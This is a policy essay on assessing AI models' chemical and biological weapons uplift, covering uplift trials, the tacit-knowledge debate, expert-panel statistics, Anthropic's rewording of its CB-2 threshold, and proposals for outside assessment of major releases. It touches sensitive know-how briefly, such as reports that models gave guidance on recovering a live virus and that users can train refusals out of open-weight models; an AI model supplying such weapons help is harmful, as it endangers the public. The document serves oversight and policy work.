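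Mowshowitz is not very worried by an uplift of 1.42 times, since he expects AI to speed up almost all mental work. He worries more about AI enabling people to do something they could not have done at all. For that concern, the pooled estimate matters less than the number of participants who finished the whole core sequence, and access to the models did not increase that number. But it also matters that five near-beginners finished it without AI in eight weeks, using ordinary websites and the equipment and materials they were given.

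### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the contrast between the two 2026 trials as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The most obvious reason is that a novice can't do laboratory work just by copying a model's answers. They have to turn the text into actions, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right next question.

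Their records partly support this. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture, although the models could read them and a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

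A long procedure also has more places to fail than a test question. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an unaided novice has an even chance at each. The novice completes all five about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chance at each step to 60% raises the total to about 8%, so a little help at every step more than doubles the chance of success. But if the novice succeeds at one step only 5% of the time and the model doesn't help with it, the total can't exceed 5%. A planning trial that left out that step could accurately measure a large uplift on the other steps and still overstate the uplift for the whole attack.

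Laboratory trials can also mislead. Before the results were available, Ho and Berg warned that such trials might overstate the danger by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it by giving participants less time and motivation than an attacker would have. Both concerns apply to the trial by Hong and colleagues. They provided the laboratory and materials, and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. They also ended the trial after eight weeks and forbade work at home.

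An assessor should therefore identify the user the verdict is about before choosing which trial to rely on. For CB-1, that user is someone with basic technical training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial included some people of this kind, since about half of its participants studied biological subjects. But it was too small to show whether they benefited more, and every model it tested is now more than a year old.

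### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the argument about what these results mean concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to write down. A biologist may see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain how. If making a weapon depends heavily on such skill, a model that can only produce text will be of limited help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

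Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that this belief creates a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this case and published accounts of virus work, they identified what makes technical projects succeed and concluded that models can put it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and reported that all gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

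Their argument is strongest against the claim that the important knowledge cannot be written down. It is less convincing about what a reader could do with written instructions. A conversation shows that the model can describe the steps, but Hong and colleagues later found that novices with newer models and a working laboratory still mostly failed. People also remember the bomb-maker because he succeeded, and nobody has a list of those who tried something similar and gave up.

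Sceptics argue that a weapons project takes manual skill, which people learn by doing and which multiple-choice tests can't measure. They also argue that it requires repeated practical testing and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that developers' tests did not fully address either objection. But they doubted that manual skill was as decisive as some sceptics believed, since virologists did not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

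The laboratory trial supports both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. In assembling DNA, the models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those errors involved information that can be written down and had little to do with manual skill, so later models may be much better at this task.

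The trial supports the view that laboratory work is a barrier, but gives less support to the usual explanation, which is missing manual skill. Better models would change little if that were the whole problem, but a repeat of the trial with today's models could turn out quite differently if wrong written advice was a large part of it. A developer that cites tacit knowledge as a reason for a low risk estimate should be able to say which step stops the attacker and what evidence it has that the current model doesn't help with that step.

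Ho and Berg did not think developers' tests gave strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule this out. That is a reasonable way to treat ambiguous evidence when the possible harm is very large, and it means an assessor can endorse the safeguards without believing the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running them for every release would be expensive.

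The dispute matters less for CB-2, where the team already has trained people and a laboratory but lacks a leading specialist's judgment about which designs are worth building.

### What a small panel can show

Assessors rely mostly on expert opinion to decide whether a model can supply that judgment, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the CB-2 verdict depends too heavily on a few people.

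Suppose a share p of all suitable experts would see serious uplift in a model. The chance that none of n randomly chosen experts sees it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n say they saw no serious uplift, the highest p compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Experts asked, none of whom sees serious uplift | Share of all such experts who might still see it |
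|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 100 | Up to 3% |

Even if three experts all see no problem, most of their profession could still see one. Three chemists assessed Mythos 5.1, and they disagreed. If one expert out of ten sees serious uplift, rather than none, the upper limit on the share of the profession who would see it rises from 26% to 39%.

These figures assume that the developer drew the experts at random from everyone with the relevant knowledge, and that the experts worked separately on the same version of the model and meant the same thing by "serious uplift". Real panels don't fully meet any of these conditions. Developers recruit people they can find, often through the same few organisations, and may give them all the same tasks. If the correlation between experts' answers is 0.3, ten experts provide roughly as much information as three independent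 ones. The limit for a unanimous panel of ten would then be above 60%.

The limit also describes what experts would say, which may differ from what is true. A hundred specialists could all be wrong about a design that none of them has been able to test. A larger panel reduces the error that comes from asking an unrepresentative few, but it doesn't correct mistakes that experts share.

A model could also help an attacker even if most experts get no serious help from it. If one specialist in ten does, a team with millions of dollars could look for such a specialist or learn to use the model in the same way. The highest rating on a panel therefore matters more than the median. An assessor could give the expert who gave that rating another week with the model to see how much help they can get from it.

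Thirty specialists in weapons-relevant biology would be hard to find for every release. An assessor can learn more from a small panel by testing the experts' judgment. The assessor could include, among the plans they review, some for harmless projects whose outcomes are known but unpublished, and see whether the panel can tell which ones worked. If the panel can't, its opinion that an attack plan would fail deserves little weight, even if it is unanimous.

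### The rewording of CB-2

Someone has to compare the experts' conclusions with the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic changed on 26 May 2026. The older version below follows *CB Threat Models* and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' policies. The newer one comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Before the change | After the change |
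|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

The reason Anthropic gives in its list of changes is that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the company called the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It also said that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would work for the new one.

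That reasoning is sound for the first row of the table. A model that can replace a leading specialist certainly helps significantly, so a model that doesn't help significantly can't replace one. But the third row changes in the other direction. An argument that a model couldn't help create something far worse than COVID-19 doesn't show that it couldn't help create something about as bad. Past arguments carry over only if they also covered the lesser harm, and an assessor would have to check each one.

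Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. This doesn't prove that the model would have crossed the old threshold, which required greater harm and described a different team. It does mean that a model can now fall short of CB-2 and still provide significant help, a change that came shortly before Anthropic assessed a model for which the distinction mattered.

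There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and almost any good research assistant would do that for a research team. A threshold that every capable model crosses would not identify the dangerous ones. Replacing a specialist is more definite, and the policy's footnotes clarify it further, for example by giving the number of specialists as "hundreds".

One footnote also sets a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, for judging whether the team would have needed the specialist. This keeps the standard from drifting as each new model is compared with the last, but few of the available trials use that baseline. Anthropic's April trial of Mythos Preview compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. A small gain over Opus 4.6 could still be a large gain over anything available in 2023, so an assessor would want a third group that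 used a 2023 model.

The criticism is mostly about who made the change and when. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic alone decided that the change was a clarification, and that outside reviewers or regulators might see it differently. Mowshowitz recalls that such thresholds were originally meant to have a company agree in advance what it would do if a model reached a certain level. He accepts that a company may sometimes loosen its rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially with a release pending. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, and accept some sacrifice in doing so. Still, he credits Anthropic and OpenAI with generally good release decisions so far, and expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as dangerous whatever the wording.

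Anthropic's behaviour gives some support to that last point. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic added protections aimed at both thresholds for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it had concluded that only CB-1 applied. That was cautious, but it makes the conclusion harder to interpret, because readers can no longer infer Anthropic's view of the model from the safeguards, or the safeguards from its view.

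If a model crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. Its policy also recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model, but only as an industry-wide standard, which Anthropic says it can't promise to meet alone. An assessor who overturned the verdict would therefore change Anthropic's stated duties only modestly, though it could considerably affect the company's public reputation.

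After the rewording, the statement "we agree that the model falls short of CB-2" is incomplete without the version of the policy. In April it would have been about whether the model gave significant help, and in September about whether it could replace specialists. An assessor could address both questions from the same evidence by reporting separately whether the model substitutes for a specialist, how much it helps a team that already has one, and what level of harm the judgment covers. Readers could then compare models assessed before and after the rewording, and would notice if a model passed only because the question had changed.

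*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that the developer define several warning levels between the thresholds in advance, each with a trigger based on partial evidence. This would leave less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in. A rule like the one Anthropic published in April, about how many experts had to give the top rating, could serve as a trigger. An assessor could then check whether the evidence had met it, which is much easier than judging whether a model can replace one of a few hundred people.

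## Deciding which releases need an outside assessment

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without publishing an outside view of the CB-2 verdict, although the company had already placed the previous model near the threshold. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio had spent three weeks assessing it. Each developer decided for itself how much outside checking its model needed. A fixed rule would instead require an outside assessment with every major release.

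### The case for a fixed rule

Test scores alone can't settle a verdict like the one on CB-2. Anthropic relied on a small group of specialists' judgment of the model, and some of what they saw is too dangerous to publish. A longer system card would help only a little, because it would still omit the most informative transcripts. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details about frontier AI in general are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, so someone outside the company has to read them on the public's behalf.

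The developer also has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch happens on time. Even in good faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and an ambiguous expert rating is easier to read as a pass when the launch is days away.

There is some evidence that outside assessors catch real problems. Testing by the British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers fixed before release, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra also led to a fix. Repairing specific faults like these is easier than responding to an assessor who disagrees with the verdict itself, because the developer would then have to choose between delaying the model, adding safeguards and publicly overruling the assessor.

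Timing matters because a release can be hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. In June, according to SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. Even after a withdrawal, users keep any advice they have saved.

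Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card proposed a minimum that would suit most launches. The assessor would receive all the non-public data behind the developer's verdict, get answers to follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusion about the risk. It would not have to run new tests or hold a copy of the model. If the red-teaming produced 40 long transcripts that each took two hours to read, two specialists who both read everything would finish in two working weeks. But their assessment would inherit any weaknesses in the developer's tests. They might notice that the testers had got too little out of the model, but they couldn't find out what a better attempt would have produced.

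SecureBio has suggested that the US government could start without an industry-wide law by requiring an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. The government would also protect developers from liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks that testers find. Companies now often define the scope of testing themselves, and no rule requires them to act on the results. The purchasing requirement would cover any company that wants federal customers, but not a developer that gives its weights away and has no interest in selling to the government.

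The liability protection is more contentious. A developer may avoid commissioning a test because a bad result could later be used in court as proof that the developer knew of the danger, and SecureBio's offer would ease that worry. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, instead argues that compliance with federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity under state law. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors, whose fees may be far smaller than the damages they could face, but warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

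A developer that could choose its own assessor might pick a lenient one and gain legal protection without rigorous scrutiny. Protection makes more sense in combination with another of Anthropic's proposals, under which government agencies would rate evaluators and could randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases.

### Objections

The most obvious drawback of an outside assessment is delay. Scientists wait longer for a useful tool, and a competitor may launch first. But the assessment can run alongside the developer's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice come to four weeks. A developer that already gives federal testers up to 30 days with a new model, as the White House has asked, could give a biosecurity assessor access during the same period without delaying the release further.

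Companies that volunteer for assessment bear most of the competitive disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear the expense while the weakest ones still expose the public to risk. This is a good reason for a common rule, though foreign competitors could ignore a rule that only one country adopts.

Each assessor also adds another way for a model or transcript to leak. The minimum proposal reduces this risk because the assessor never holds the model and can read the files at the developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues propose using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. Members of these teams see confidential files but stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. A developer can also split the material so that no single assessor sees all of it. Anthropic proposes that assessors who need a reduced-safeguard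 variant have a legal duty to protect it in proportion to the harm its theft could cause, which may be expensive for a small nonprofit.

Even a trustworthy assessor is one more person who knows the hazardous information. An assessor who runs new red-teaming sessions, rather than only reading existing transcripts, also creates new dangerous text. That is a reason to start with the existing evidence and order new tests only when that evidence leaves the verdict in doubt.

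Qualified assessors are scarce, but assessing every major release would take fewer people than the shortage might suggest. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, across all kinds of risk. If six large developers each had four major releases a year, and each assessment took five specialists 20 business days, the 24 assessments would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 people's work for a year. At the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, they would cost between $7 million and $14 million in total, much less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest in evaluation.

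Bunched releases are a bigger difficulty. If the 24 releases fell at random through the year, about two assessments would be in progress on an average day, but four or more would overlap about 12% of the time. Real releases probably bunch more than that, because companies respond to one another. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1, for example, came out about a week apart. Four assessments at once would require 20 specialists with rare expertise and no disqualifying ties. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting and training academics, who already have many of the skills. They also warn that if demand exceeds supply, auditors will produce poor work. A new rule might therefore begin with models near a threshold and expand later.

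People may also read too much into an assessment. "Tested by SecureBio" can sound as if the model was found safe, even if SecureBio had six days and looked at one part of the question. A simple seal of approval would make this worse. Virginia passed legislation in 2026 ordering a study of such a scheme, in which companies could voluntarily submit systems for expert bodies to check and would earn a seal if they complied.

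METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail label could not have conveyed both conclusions. Weapons assessments could face the same problem, since a model might cross CB-2 while strong safeguards kept the risk low. An assessor should therefore report separately on the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and list what it did not examine.

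Whether an outside assessment wastefully repeats government work, as some critics will say, depends on what the government tested. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the current White House framework is for testing hacking capabilities. A month of those tests reveals very little about what a model can do in virology. If a government body has tested for chemical and biological uplift and can state publicly whether it agrees with the developer, a private assessor could skip those tests and review the rest. Anthropic thinks a government agency could eventually replace independent evaluators. For now, governments can't count on access either, as the UK institute reportedly found with Mythos 5.1.

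### The case for letting developers decide

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, argues that developers should choose the timing and depth of outside assessments most likely to produce useful results, given the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. For a model far from any threshold, a targeted check of a few claims may be enough. For a model at or near one, the developer might also want an assessor to apply its own methods.

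Repeating a developer's whole set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the tests depend on trade secrets. A rule that counted only work on the final checkpoint would also shift assessors' work from early advice on test design to the busiest weeks before a launch. The field lacks technical standards, so two assessors' results may not be comparable. Brundage and colleagues favour audits, but worry that rigid standards would lead to box-ticking.

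The weakness in the Forum's case is that the developer decides how much assessment a model needs by judging how close the model is to a threshold, which is the same judgment an outside assessor would check. By the Forum's reasoning, Mythos 5.1 was a strong candidate for outside review, but none appeared.

A rule can determine whether a release is assessed without setting the depth of the assessment. The developer and the assessor would agree on the depth and give their reasons in the system card. A cheap new model in a familiar family might get a three-day document review, while a model close to CB-2 might get a month of testing. If the assessor wanted a deeper assessment than the developer would allow, it could add a sentence saying so.

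### What counts as a major release

The rule would need a definition of "major release" that a company can't easily evade. Version numbers won't work because the developer chooses them. The amount of computing used in initial training is also a poor guide because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers now get more of their improvement from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from letting the model use more computing while it answers.

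Anthropic uses training compute only to decide which companies its proposed rules would cover. The rules would apply to companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and which either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish a system card when they offer a model for general access if it is materially more capable than their earlier models in a listed area of risk, or if it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

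Those two conditions would also work as triggers for an outside assessment, but they miss some important cases. For chemical and biological weapons, a release could count as major if, compared with the last version an outsider assessed, it meets any of the tests below.

| Trigger | Practical test | Example | Suitable depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | The developer can't show, on tests it named in advance, that the model is no better at the relevant biology and chemistry | Mythos 5.1, modestly more capable than a model already near CB-2 | Experts' ratings and transcripts, with new tests if the verdict is close |
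| Weaker safeguards | The model refuses fewer dangerous requests, or the developer removes a layer of protection | Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser biological safeguards | Refusal tests on every version that customers can use |
| Wider access | A new group of users gets the model | GPT-5.6, which OpenAI planned to offer to trusted partners first and then to everyone | A review of the safeguards, usually without new capability tests |
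| Internal deployment | Staff or contractors begin routine use of a model more capable than any that outsiders have assessed | The stronger internal model in Anthropic's August risk report | A check of who has access and which safeguards cover them |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model | Reflection's Beam | Full capability tests, including fine-tuning, before release |

A developer has to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders assessed, or small gains will add up unnoticed. Suppose a five-point rise on some test triggers an assessment, and a developer releases four models in a row, each scoring four points higher than the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, none of the releases triggers an assessment, even though the fourth model scores 16 points higher than the last one assessed. Comparing with the assessed model instead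 would trigger an assessment at the second release, which scores eight points higher.

The size of a capability gain matters less near a threshold, because even a small gain may take the model across it. Once a developer has described a model as close to CB-2, it would be sensible to treat every more capable successor as a major release.

Safeguards can weaken without a new release, as GPT-5.5's falling BioTIER scores showed. Such a change should therefore trigger an outside assessment, whether or not the developer gives the model a new name. Weekly automated tests could alert the assessor when refusals fall by more than an agreed amount.

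Internal deployment is easy to overlook because a rule about releases would not cover a model that the company keeps for itself. Employees can still misuse such a model, and outsiders can steal it. The problem with Anthropic's contractors also showed how widely "internal" access can spread.

An open-weight release is the clearest case for an outside assessment. The developer can't run classifiers on other people's computers, and users can train the refusals away, so the model's underlying ability matters much more than its safeguards. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss model, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise drafts of its risk assessment, which focused on fine-tuning the model to increase dangerous capabilities.

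Any definition will cover some harmless updates and miss some dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt the harmless updates. The missed models are harder to deal with. A small model trained on biological data might be dangerous despite poor general scores, and a rule that applies only to very large companies would not cover it. If the rule applied to every start-up, some would abandon a product rather than pay for an audit.

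### Every release or every six months

Anthropic's framework relies mainly on periodic review. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly bring in an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and system cards, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would then have to publish a review of the latest risk report, but would not have to publish one for each new model.

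Under that schedule, a model released soon after a report's cutoff date, as Mythos 5.1 was, can be on sale for a long time before anyone reviews it. If Anthropic's next report comes six months after the August one, it will appear in mid-February 2027. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. At that pace, the first public review to cover Mythos 5.1 would appear in late April or early May, about eight months after the model's release.

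Periodic review is better for problems unrelated to a launch. For example, an assessor who looked only at each new model would have had little reason to ask about Anthropic's contractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the timing on how fast things change, with governance and security reviewed once or twice a year, models reviewed when the developer releases them, and fast-changing settings monitored continuously. Each finding would include the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

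Doing both need not double the work. When a new model arrives in April, an assessor who spent February on the company's threat models and safeguards can concentrate on what has changed.

### Rules and promises in December 2026

No US rule yet requires an outside chemical or biological assessment with each major release. The European Code comes closest.

| Measure | Legal force | Outside chemical or biological assessment |
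|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories must arrange outside evaluations, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Companies must disclose outside involvement but need not have any |
| White House framework, August | Voluntary | None known, as the tests concern hacking |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | An external auditor, with no deadline for finishing the work |
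| Anthropic's proposals, June | None | Regular review of biological risk, but not of chemical risk |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company governance | Only if the trust asks for a review |

A developer that signs and follows the EU Code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires independent outside evaluations, including after the model goes on the market, but only if the developer can find qualified assessors. Much like a capability trigger, it exempts a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Developers report to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish everything, so an evaluation could exist without appearing in a system card. As of January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code.

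California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Other states, including New York, have produced their own AI safety bills (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). OpenAI wants a single US federal standard to replace state laws. Anthropic opposes replacing them unless the federal law is at least as strong, and it supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation.

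The White House framework stems from an order President Trump signed on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government and chosen partners access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use a secret test of cyber ability to decide which models it covers, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

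"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. That gives officials a lot of power over a release, but the public doesn't learn what they tested or concluded.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They set no date for the auditor to finish. The published commitment is only to hire an auditor, so a company could apparently meet it with one that has no expertise in biology or chemistry.

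Legislation may follow, as the House of Representatives has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator. Such a body could spread the cost and make results comparable, but it would be testing the companies that founded it.

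Anthropic's governance allows an outside review of a risk report but doesn't guarantee one, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether to request it. This power is most useful when the company would prefer to avoid a review, so the trust should say in advance when it will use it. For example, it could request a review when the company itself describes a verdict as close.

### What developers do now

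Developers' practices vary more than their promises. The entries for Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers come from Brundage and colleagues and describe the situation in January 2026.

| Developer | Outside work on chemical and biological risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra before release | No outside verdict on whether a model falls short of Critical, and little on chemistry |
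| Anthropic | Specialists and test designers contributed to the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and SecureBio has reviewed one risk report | No published outside view of the Mythos 5.1 verdict |
| Google | Has engaged outside parties | Less public detail about the arrangements |
| Meta, Mistral and xAI | Variable | No consistent practice from one release to the next |
| Chinese developers | No known outside testing before release | Outsiders test the models only once they are public |

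OpenAI has the most regular practice of outside assessment. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published after the Mythos 5.1 card, also reports Sequitur Research's exercise on laboratory work. But customers had the model before they could read SecureBio's own summary of its findings.

Anthropic has been more open to outside review in other areas, mostly by METR. In October, it also reported early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. SecureBio measured Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in November, which helps in judging the model's safeguards but not its position relative to CB-2. Anthropic could most simply catch up with OpenAI by giving SecureBio the evidence behind its next CB-2 verdict and printing SecureBio's conclusion in the card.

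Comparison is hardest for developers of open models. Reflection ran and published its own small uplift trial for Beam, which is more than many developers do, but it was not an outside assessment. Anyone can test an open model once it is released, and SecureBio has run BioTIER on DeepSeek's models without needing an invitation. But a worrying result after release comes too late to keep people from downloading the model.
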